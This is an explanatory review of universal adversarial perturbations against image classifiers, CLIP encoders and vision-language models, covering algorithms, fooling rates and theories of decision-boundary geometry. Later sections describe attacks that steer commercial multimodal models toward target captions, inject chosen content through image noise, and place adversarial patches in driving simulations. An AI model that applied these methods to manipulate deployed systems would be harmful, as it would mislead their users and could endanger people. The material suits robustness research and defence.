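# Universal adversarial perturbations: versions made without training images, versions not bounded by a p-norm, and the difficulty of object detectors

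## Adversarial perturbations, norm bounds and fooling rates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model's output wrong or different. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. A slight change to the pixels, in the right pattern, can change the label even though a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and computed a separate perturbation for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single perturbation that changes a model's output on most inputs from a distribution. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that UAPs exist for the leading image classifiers of the time.

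### Images, losses and input gradients

Each pixel of an ordinary colour image holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a vector x with 150,528 entries. A classifier is a function k from such vectors to labels. Most experiments on universal perturbations use ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The classifier computes a probability for each label, and k(x) is the label with the highest probability.

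A network's predicted label changes in jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to make small adjustments. Training therefore relies on a loss, a number that varies continuously and grows as the network's probability for the right label falls. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the right label a probability of 90%, and 4.6 when the probability is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable quantity. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the slopes for the network's weights to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attack uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute the slopes for the pixel values instead, then changes the pixels to increase the loss while the weights stay fixed.

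Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step that moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up if increasing it raises the model's loss and down if increasing it lowers the loss. They explained why this works using a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of values even though the limit on each stays the same. With 150,528 values and weights of average size 0.01, a change of one brightness level per value shifts the sum by about 1,505. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, with an expected effect of zero and a typical shift of about 4 if the weights are all equal in size. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors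 argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### Norm bounds and projection

A perturbation of unlimited size could replace the whole image, so the standard practice is to bound its p-norm. The p-norm of a vector v is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For p = 2 this is ordinary length. As p goes to infinity, the p-norm approaches the largest absolute entry, so the infinity norm, or max-norm, of a perturbation is the largest absolute change it makes to any single value in the image. A bound ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ confines v to a ball of radius ξ, which is round for p = 2 and a cube for the max-norm.

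The usual bound is a max-norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. On a 0 to 1 scale this is 10/255, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives as the popular choice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also used a 2-norm bound of 2,000. An average ImageNet validation image has a max-norm of about 250 and a 2-norm of about 50,000, so each bound is about 4% of the corresponding image norm. The two bounds still allow different perturbations. Changing every entry of a 224 by 224 image by 10 gives a 2-norm of about 3,880, far over the 2-norm bound. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 2,000 can change about 60 entries by the entire brightness range and leave the rest alone.

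A gradient step can move a perturbation outside its norm ball, and projection then moves it back to the nearest point in the ball. For the 2-norm, projection shrinks the whole vector to length ξ. For the max-norm, it clips each entry separately, so any entry above ξ becomes ξ and any entry below −ξ becomes −ξ.

In this example, a grey image has three pixels, x = (120, 40, 246), and earlier steps have built up the perturbation v = (8, −3, 9). The gradient of the loss at x + v is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), so the loss rises if the first and third pixels get brighter and the second gets darker. A step of size 4 along the signs of the gradient changes v to (12, −7, 13), and clipping to a max-norm bound of 10 gives (10, −7, 10). Adding this to the image gives (130, 33, 256), and since no pixel can exceed 255, a second clip reduces the last value to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*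 (2019) notes that this second clip is necessary in practice. Under a 2-norm bound of 10, projection would instead scale the vector (12, −7, 13), which has length 19.0, down to (6.3, −3.7, 6.8).

Repeating the step and the projection gives projected gradient descent. It is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A much worse perturbation might still exist in the ball, but on this evidence gradient methods are unlikely to find it.

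### One vector for many images

Let μ be a distribution of images, such as natural photographs. Following Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors, a vector v is a universal perturbation for the classifier k if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here ξ is the size budget and δ is the share of failures that the attacker tolerates. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation must change the label of at least 80% of images. The definition does not fix δ, so "universal" is a matter of degree, and it does not ask for the smallest such vector or for a unique one. (Many later papers use δ for the perturbation itself.)

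An attacker computes an image-specific perturbation to change the label of one chosen image, but computes a universal perturbation before choosing the images it has to work on. Attacking a new photograph then only requires adding the perturbation to it, with no further computation on the model. Universal perturbations are harder to find, because any that works on an image also qualifies as an image-specific perturbation for it, while an image-specific perturbation is rarely universal. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that on ImageNet a max-norm of 2 is often enough for image-specific attacks to do considerable damage to an ordinary classifier, whereas earlier work on universal perturbations had used 10.

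For each update, most current methods add the same vector v to every image in a group, called a batch, and step along the gradient of the average loss. In the three-pixel example, the image had the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If a second image in the batch has the gradient (−0.7, −0.4, 0.1), the average is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.1). The shared step darkens the first pixel, which raises the loss on the second image but lowers it on the first image. A universal perturbation accumulates the parts of the gradients that the images share, and much of the rest cancels out.

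In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) updated a single vector 1,600 times, going through 10,000 training images 20 times in batches of 125. They used the network's predictions on the clean images as the labels to move away from. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle raise the average loss indefinitely by raising the loss on one image. Shafahi's team pointed out this flaw and capped each image's loss to prevent it.

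### Random noise as a control

Any disturbance changes some labels, so a perturbation's fooling rate means little unless it is compared with that of random noise. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) added noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 to ImageNet images, which changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of the labels on six networks. Such noise may be weaker than a computed perturbation with the same max-norm, because few of its entries lie near the limit; its 2-norm is only about 2,240 on a 224 by 224 image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors matched the 2-norms instead, at 2,000, and their random vectors also changed only about 10% of labels. A fooling rate near 10% on ImageNet is therefore roughly what random noise would achieve.

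Szegedy's group had found a starker contrast between noise and image-specific perturbations on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network classified 51% of them correctly. Image-specific perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### Transfer, white-box and black-box tests

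A perturbation is universal if it works across many images, and it transfers if it works on a model or task other than the one it was computed on. Either property can occur without the other. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the attacked model's parameters and can take gradients through it. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the parameters, and may either query the model with altered images and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and apply it to the attacked one. The second method is the usual test for UAPs.

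Definitions of "black-box" differ in how much the attacker may know. In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) allow the attacker some knowledge of the model's architecture or training procedure, a setting other authors would call semi-black-box. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu are stricter, and call an attack "semi white-box" if the attacker has the target's training images, even if the network itself is unknown.

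*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) shows how much white-box and black-box results can differ. At the usual budget of 10/255, a UAP computed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 on 91.9% of images and the smaller ResNet-18 on 63.4%. It fooled ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, on only 12.2%, hardly more than the rate for random noise on convolutional networks. A UAP computed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 37.2% of images. Two models of a third type, the MLP-Mixer, failed on more than 95% of images regardless of which network the UAP was computed on. The paper gives no clear explanation for this. Because the Mixers' fooling rate barely depended on the source network, it probably reflects their weakness more than the quality of the perturbations.

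### What the fooling rate counts

Experimenters can't compute a probability over all natural photographs, so they estimate it with the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is applied. On ImageNet the test set is usually the 50,000 validation images, which gives a fooling rate of 80% a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. When a perturbation made for one model is tested on a second, the second model's predictions on the perturbed images are compared with its own predictions on the clean images, as *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) explains.

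This definition does not use the true label. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right, and a perturbation changes the predicted label of 60 images. Of these, the classifier originally had 35 right and 25 wrong, and 5 of the 25 become correct. The fooling rate is 60%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. Some papers count only images that the model classified correctly at the start. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, does this and also uses the name "fooling rate". By that count, the rate in the example is 35 out of 70, or 50%.

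The fall in accuracy on a test set can never exceed the fooling rate, because a network only loses a correct answer when its predicted label changes. Shafahi's team reported that one of their UAPs, with a max-norm of 8, reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The fooling rate must therefore have been at least 81.9%.

The fooling rate also doesn't reflect what the new label is. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and a switch from one breed to another counts as much as a switch from a dog to a lorry. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measured how far down the network's ranking an attack pushes the original label. DeepFool, an image-specific method that looks for the nearest change of label, almost always swapped the first and second candidates. In 10,000 images it never pushed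 the original label below third place. UAPs often pushed it much further down, but the fooling rate does not measure this difference.

*LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images at once, reports success rates that rise significantly with the size budget, so a rate quoted without its norm and bound is hard to interpret. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) reports that perturbations computed from one collection of images lose effectiveness on another, so the choice of test images matters too.

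### What an object detector outputs

The fooling rate does not carry over directly to object detectors, because a detector's output has no single label for a perturbation to change. A classifier returns one label per image, but a detector returns a list that may be empty or hold dozens of boxes. Each entry has four numbers that define a rectangle, a class such as "car", and a confidence score. The network scores thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, and many detectors also compute an objectness score for whether a box contains any object at all. Several candidates usually cover the same object, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS drops the boxes whose score is below a threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the next-best remaining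 box. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares with sides of 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.67. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring square.

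## The first universal perturbations for image classifiers

With the methods known before 2016, an attacker who wanted to fool a classifier on a thousand photographs had to compute a separate perturbation for each one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a way to compute a single perturbation for all of them. Their algorithm still computes a step for each image, but it adds every step to the same vector and starts each new step from that vector's current value.

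### The original UAP algorithm

The algorithm takes a set of m images, a trained classifier, a norm bound ξ and a target fooling rate of 1 − δ. The perturbation v starts at zero. The algorithm then goes through the images one by one:

1. It adds v to the image xᵢ. If the classifier's label already differs from the one it gave the clean image, the algorithm moves on to the next image.
2. If the label has not changed, the algorithm looks for the shortest extra vector Δvᵢ that changes the label of xᵢ + v.
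3. It adds Δvᵢ to v and projects the sum back into the norm ball of radius ξ.

After each full pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate of the perturbation v on the whole set. It stops if the rate is above the target and otherwise starts another pass.

The difficult part is finding the shortest extra vector. A decision boundary is the surface where a network scores two labels equally, and in a deep network it is curved, so nobody can simply calculate its nearest point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors approximated it with DeepFool, which three of the four had developed earlier. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. Let f_c be the score of the current label and f_j the score of some other label j. The gap f_c − f_j closes fastest along the direction w_j = ∇f_j − ∇f_c, at a rate of ‖w_j‖ per unit of distance, so the estimated distance to the boundary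 with label j is

(f_c − f_j) / ‖w_j‖

The label with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. A label that trails by 2 points and closes the gap by 0.2 points per unit of distance is 10 units away, while one that trails by 3 points and closes the gap by 0.5 points per unit is only 6 units away. DeepFool steps towards the label with the smallest estimated distance, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the classifier's label changes.

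Suppose, for example, that images have only two pixels and the set contains two images, A and B. A's label changes if the perturbation raises the first pixel by at least 4. B's label changes if the increases in the two pixels add up to at least 8. If the algorithm visits A first, it sets v to (4, 0). Changing B's label then requires a further increase of 4, and the shortest step raises both pixels by 2, giving (6, 2). If the algorithm visits B first, the shortest step is (4, 4). This also changes A's label, so the algorithm skips A and stops.

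Both vectors fool both images, but (6, 2) has a length of 6.3 and (4, 4) a length of 5.7. No vector shorter than (4, 4) fools both, and the algorithm finds (4, 4) only if it starts with B. Each step is the shortest for a single image, given the steps before it, but the sum of these steps may not be the shortest vector for the whole set. The algorithm also never looks for a shorter v, because it stops as soon as enough images change label within the budget. A max-norm bound adds another mismatch, because DeepFool keeps the 2-norm of each step small while the projection limits the largest entry.

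Projection can also undo progress. With a max-norm bound of 5, the algorithm would clip (6, 2) to (5, 2), which still fools A but no longer fools B. On each later pass, it would take another step for B, but clipping would remove the part of the step on the first pixel. Each step would therefore close only half of the remaining gap, and v would slowly approach (5, 3). The algorithm is not guaranteed to reach its target, and if the bound is tight enough, no vector within it can.

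Because the order of the images matters, reshuffling the set gives a different perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team computed five for GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google, and compared each pair by the normalised inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine never exceeded 0.1, so the perturbations were at least 84 degrees apart. Two random vectors with as many entries (150,528) would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so some pairs may still have had more in common than chance would explain. The five also look alike, with the same kind of swirling texture. This is possible because a texture shifted by a few pixels can look the same to a person and yet be almost perpendicular to the original as a vector. GoogLeNet therefore has many universal perturbations, and a defender who learns to recognise one still has to deal with the others.

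### Fooling rates and transfer on six networks

In the main experiment, the team computed a perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per label. They then measured fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, which had played no part in computing the perturbations. The last two columns of the table show how often each network's max-norm perturbation fooled the other five networks.

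| Network | Fooling rate, max-norm 10 | Fooling rate, 2-norm 2,000 | Transfer to the other five, range | Transfer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9–74.0% | 49.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1–71.8% | 50.4% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8–73.1% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6–73.5% | 61.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2–46.2% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5–50.5% | 47.1% |

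Every rate in the table is far above the roughly 10% that random noise achieves. The rates on the validation images were also within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on the 10,000 images used to compute the perturbations, so the algorithm had not merely found a vector suited to those images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. The team attributed this generalization to similarities between the decision boundaries around different images.

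In this experiment, the networks' vulnerability ranking depends on the norm. VGG-16 is among the least vulnerable under the max-norm bound but is the most vulnerable under the 2-norm bound.

Transfer rates range from 39.2%, for the GoogLeNet perturbation on VGG-16, to 74.0%, for the CaffeNet perturbation on VGG-F. The four rates above 70% are all between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and CaffeNet and VGG-F share AlexNet's general layout. Without those pairs, the highest rate is 64.0%. The paper singles out the VGG-19 perturbation because it fooled every other network on at least 53.6% of images, but the VGG-16 perturbation had a slightly higher minimum and mean. An attacker who did not know which of the six networks was in use could have chosen either perturbation and expected it to change the label on more than half of images.

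Transfer between two networks can also be stronger in one direction. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 55.8% of images, while CaffeNet's fooled VGG-16 on only 39.9%. CaffeNet has the second-highest fooling rate in the table under the max-norm bound, so perturbations computed on an easily fooled network don't necessarily transfer well.

These rates depend on the algorithm as well as the networks, and later algorithms find stronger perturbations. Zhang and colleagues ran the original method on GoogLeNet in 2025 and got a fooling rate of 55.0%, well below the 78.9% of 2016. This gap suggests that the original algorithm is sensitive to its setup. A later method, AT-UAP, reached 92.6% in the same comparison. Across GoogLeNet and four other networks, AT-UAP fooled an average of 71.2% of images, compared with 44.6% for the original method. The original method's rates are therefore best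 read as a lower limit on how vulnerable a network is.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli's team drew a graph for GoogLeNet to show how the perturbation changes labels. Each node is an ImageNet label, and an arrow runs from label i to label j if the perturbation made the network classify most images of class i as j. The graph consists of separate clusters, and most of the arrows in each cluster point to the same label.

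Part of this pattern comes from the way the team built the graph. Only one label can receive a majority of a class's images, so each node has at most one outgoing arrow. But the arrows could have pointed to hundreds of different labels, and they converge on several dominant ones. The algorithm does not target these labels, since DeepFool moves an image toward whichever boundary is nearest. The team hypothesized that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in one direction moves many unrelated photographs into the same region. The graph is consistent with this hypothesis but does not test it.

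### Image encoders of the 2020s

The six networks date from 2012 to 2015, and all were trained on ImageNet's labels. Many later systems instead use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) that other components use. Developers usually train encoders on very large collections of images without hand-made labels.

The original algorithm still works on some encoders trained without labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) applied it to seven such encoders and one conventional network. Under attack, the seven encoders classified between 8.6% and 24.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 13.7% for the conventional network, so training without labels gave no consistent protection. A more recent method, FG-UAP, reduced the accuracy of all eight to below 5%.

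CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the most important encoder design for current vision-language models. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its caption. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of sentences such as "an image of a jay" and picking the closest. It has no fixed list of labels, so an attack needs a different loss. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) minimised the similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed and clean images, which requires neither labels nor text.

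They wanted a perturbation that would transfer to CLIP encoders they had not used, so they computed it on many encoders at once. Their largest pool held 64. Since computing gradients through all 64 at every update would be slow, the method picks 16 each time, using a rule from the theory of gambling machines with unknown payoffs. Each encoder i gets the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of its loss, nᵢ is how often the method has picked it, and n is the total number of picks. An encoder scores highly if the perturbation has so far failed to fool it or if the method has rarely tried it. The rest is the usual signed gradient step and projection, with a max-norm bound of 12/255, slightly above the bound of 2016.

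Huang's team measured success by the relative fall in a model's score rather than by the fooling rate. If an encoder's accuracy drops from 70% to 25.6%, it has lost 63.4% of its score, although the fall is 44.4 percentage points. By this measure, one perturbation reduced the accuracy of nine unseen CLIP encoders by an average of 63.4% on ImageNet and 75.6% across eight image collections. The reductions were 31.2% and 48.4% when the team computed the perturbation on a single encoder, and 56.0% and 69.2% when they used a pool of 16.

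The number of different encoders matters more than the rule for choosing among them. Picking at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9% across the eight collections, 2.3 points less than the scoring rule. The type of encoder matters too. Perturbations computed on convolutional CLIP encoders did poorly against vision transformers, while those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. Earlier tests had found the same imbalance between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

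Perturbations made for the old kind of classifier also reduce the accuracy of CLIP encoders. One computed on three ImageNet classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, removed 30.9% of their ImageNet accuracy, about as much as Huang's single-encoder version. Adversarial training has a much larger effect. The average accuracy loss across the eight collections fell to 13.4% and 6.6% on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images.

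In the same experiments, a single label dominated far more when the list of labels was short. The perturbation made a CLIP encoder label 99.2% of images as "ray", the fish, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 87.6% as "ship" on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the most common label, "jay", covered only 18.0% of images. A dominant label also limits the success rate, because an encoder that labels every image "ship" is still right for a tenth of CIFAR-10. The average loss of 87.6% on that collection (the same figure by coincidence) is therefore close to the most that a single dominant label can cause.

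To a person, many of these perturbations look like faint buildings mixed with scraps of lettering, but the encoder evidently responds to something else. Its most common answer for a collection of scene photographs was "cheese factory", and its three most common answers for food photographs were all cheese dishes.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and replies in text. Most connect an image encoder to a language model, so a perturbation that disrupts the encoder may disrupt the whole system. Huang's team tried their CLIP perturbation on four open models without further computation. On a standard captioning benchmark, BLIP-2 lost 64.1% of its score and OpenFlamingo 53.3%, but LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 lost less than 30%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on a set of questions from blind users fell by only 4.0%. Some altered captions still partly matched the image. For example,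 LLaVA described an image of a river in front of mountains as a book cover showing a river and a building.

*LAMP*, the attack on models that take several images at once, also works on the language model's side. It assumes that the attacker controls only some of the images in a query, such as the advertisements on a web page. The method learns two perturbations on one open model, Mantis-CLIP. One term of its loss increases attention to the perturbed images while the model processes the clean ones, so that the disturbance spreads. At 12/255, the average success rate on seven open models, including Mantis-CLIP, was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier methods. Any incorrect answer counts as a success, even if the model would have got the question wrong without the attack, so the lead over earlier methods is easier to interpret than the rate itself.

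Changing a model's answer is far easier than controlling what it says. Liu and Lao (*VisInject*, 2026) tried to make four open models produce chosen content, such as a web address, by adding the same faint noise to different photographs. At a noise level of 16/255, 66.4% of 6,615 answers changed in wording, and a language model acting as judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely different. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the chosen content, and two contained it word for word.

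The 66.4% is an average over four models. Nearly all the answers of three models changed, but none of BLIP-2's did, although Liu and Lao had used BLIP-2 in computing the attack. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the answers. It does not resist all universal perturbations, since Huang's damaged its captioning more than that of any other model tested, and with a smaller budget. Liu and Lao constructed their attack differently from Huang's. They first computed an obviously artificial image that provoked the chosen reply, then used a second network to convert it into noise for ordinary photographs. They found that the conversion erased part of the content. They list several possible reasons why BLIP-2 was unaffected, including that it reduces images to a lower resolution, but did not test them.

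In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method to steer commercial models whose parameters are secret. They chose 100 target pictures and computed one perturbation for each. Adding that perturbation to any photograph should make a model describe the target picture. They computed each perturbation from 20 photographs, with a bound of 16/255, by moving the perturbed photographs' embeddings in several open encoders towards those of the target. At each update they compared a photograph with several random crops of the target, because a single crop gives a noisy gradient and averaging over m independent crops divides its variance by m. They also started each computation from a perturbation prepared on many other targets. Starting from zero instead reduced success on GPT-4o from 61.7%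 to 52.0%.

The test used 30 new photographs per target. The attack succeeded on 61.7% of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 56.7% with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Anthropic's Claude. A targeted version of the ordinary UAP approach succeeded on 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7%. All three companies have since released newer models. The criterion for success was also lenient. The attacked model captioned both the perturbed photograph and the target, and the attack counted as a success if the similarity between the captions was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, 52.0% of the captions contained at least one of three keywords for the target, but only 9.9% contained all three. Even so, the perturbations often conveyed the target's general subject to a model that the attacker could not inspect, which is much more than Liu and Lao's attack achieved with specific phrases.

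Lu's experiment also measures the difference between universal and image-specific perturbations. Against GPT-4o, the strongest image-specific method in the comparison succeeded on 93.0% of the photographs used to compute its perturbations, but only 3.3% of new ones. The universal perturbations had a slightly lower success rate on the photographs used to compute them, 85.5%, but kept most of their effect on new ones.

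Attackers who accept a visible change can control the output more precisely. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) replaces 7 of the 577 patches into which the captioning model BLIP divides an image, with no limit on how much their pixels can change. The same patches, computed on 20 images with full access to the model, were used on every photograph and produced the chosen captions 94–96% of the time. Fewer patches gave uneven results. With three, the attack succeeded on 78% of images for the word "balloon" and 14% for "bulbs".

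Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed printed-style patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator, where a patch has to keep working as the car approaches. They tested three driving models and reported transfer rates of 73–91%, where the transfer rate is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. Patches made for another model produced the unsafe output in 64.7–79.4% of video frames, compared with 78.5–89.1% for patches made for the model being tested. Each patch had to work in only one of two simulated scenes, a much narrower range of images than the 50,000 photographs in the 2016 test.

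## Why one perturbation can fool most images

On CaffeNet, random vectors with a 2-norm of 2,000 change the label of about 10% of ImageNet images, while a universal perturbation of the same length changes about 85%. The shortest perturbation that changes a single image's label is much shorter than either, because it points directly at the nearest decision boundary. A random vector in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it has to be about √d times as long to cross the same boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the length a random vector needs at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. With d at about 150,000, the nearest boundary would be roughly 50 units away.

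They argued that if the boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as a random one. A tenth of that length is enough, so the boundaries must have something in common. Researchers have looked for this shared structure in the boundaries' orientation and curvature, in the network's hidden layers and in the features that the perturbation contains.

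### Boundaries with similar orientations

The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction, the normal, gives the boundary's orientation near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team computed normals for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix.

The singular values of such a matrix show how far the columns overlap. If 100 columns all point the same way, the first singular value is 10 and the other 99 are zero, while if the columns are all perpendicular, every singular value is 1. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, and their singular values fell slowly. Those of CaffeNet's normals fell quickly, so a small number of directions account for much of the variation among the normals.

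The team tested this by drawing a random vector of 2-norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, those with the largest singular values. This vector fooled nearly 38% of images that were not used to find the singular vectors.

A rough calculation shows why the restriction helps. In the full space, a random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 5 along any given normal, far short of the 50 needed to cross the boundary. In a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, the typical component is 2,000/√100 = 200. The vector points towards the boundary only half the time. If the components follow a normal distribution, about 40% of them exceed 50 in the right direction, close to the measured 38%. The original algorithm reaches 85% because it searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

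In the extreme case, a classifier has two labels and one flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel. Suppose it gives a two-pixel image the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 50, and labels it "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image (10, 10) scores 20 and is labeled "cat", while (6, 3) scores −20 and is labeled "dog". Both are 4 units from the boundary. The perturbation (−3, −4), which has length 5, lowers every score by 25. The first image's score drops to −5, which changes its label to "dog", but the second's drops to −45, so its label stays the same. The opposite perturbation, (3, 4), changes the second image's label to "cat" but doesn't change the first's. A single vector can flip only one of the two classes, so if the classes are equally common, its fooling rate can't exceed 50%.

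Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how far flat boundaries can explain the result for classifiers with more labels. They measured length in units of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary, and for simplicity took this distance to be the same for all images. If all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a vector of length

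√(em) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718,

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images when it is either added or subtracted. Allowing both signs sidesteps the problem of the cat and the dog, but it also makes the vector less than a true universal perturbation.

For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives 82 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 50, the length is about 4,100, or twice the budget of 2,000. Capturing the normals of a deep network typically takes more dimensions than the network has labels, and with m = 1,000 the length rises to about 13,000. The formula is only an upper limit on the length needed, so shorter universal perturbations may exist, but similar orientations alone don't guarantee them.

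### Boundaries that curve in the same directions

The same 2017 paper proposes that curvature explains the rest. If an image lies 1 unit inside a circular boundary with a radius of 50, moving it perpendicular to the shortest way out reaches the boundary after √(50² − 49²) ≈ 9.9 units in either direction. The same move would never reach a flat boundary. A boundary that bends around the image like this has positive curvature. If the boundaries near many images bend around them along the same direction, one vector in that direction can fool them all, and the 50% limit of the flat two-label classifier no longer applies.

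The theorem again sets the distance to the nearest boundary to 1 for every image. It has two assumptions:

1. Within a distance ρ of almost every image, a quadratic surface encloses the region where the classifier keeps the image's label.
2. There is an m-dimensional subspace in which most directions have strong positive curvature. More exactly, for almost every image, a random direction in the subspace has a probability of at least 1 − β of having curvature κ or more. The boundary then lies inside a circle whose radius is proportional to 1/κ, in the plane that contains this direction and the normal.

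The conclusion is that some vector v of length at most

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The term 1/√κ covers the sideways distance to the curved boundary. The other term allows for a vector that points partly away from the boundary, a risk that shrinks as m grows. For illustration, m = 100, κ = 0.04 and δ = 0.1 give a length of about 11, compared with 165 under the flat model. With β = 0.05, the guaranteed fooling rate is 85%.

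The proof averages over random vectors in the subspace, so it also implies that such vectors should work without further optimisation. An experiment tested this on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10. It used 100 training images to find the directions with the largest average curvature, then drew random vectors from the span of those directions. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of the validation images at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the span of the normals fooled fewer images than either method.

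Other measurements support this explanation. On both LeNet and CaffeNet, perturbations from the original algorithm lay along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not explicitly search for curvature. Random directions were almost flat. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another network also shared directions, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

Curvature is not a sufficient explanation, however. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily an image can be fooled depends on its distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, so curved boundaries are not easier to attack in general, although in neural networks the curved directions tend to be the vulnerable ones. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) adds that the theorem's curvature condition is hard to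 check in practice, because it refers to the nearest boundary point of every image.

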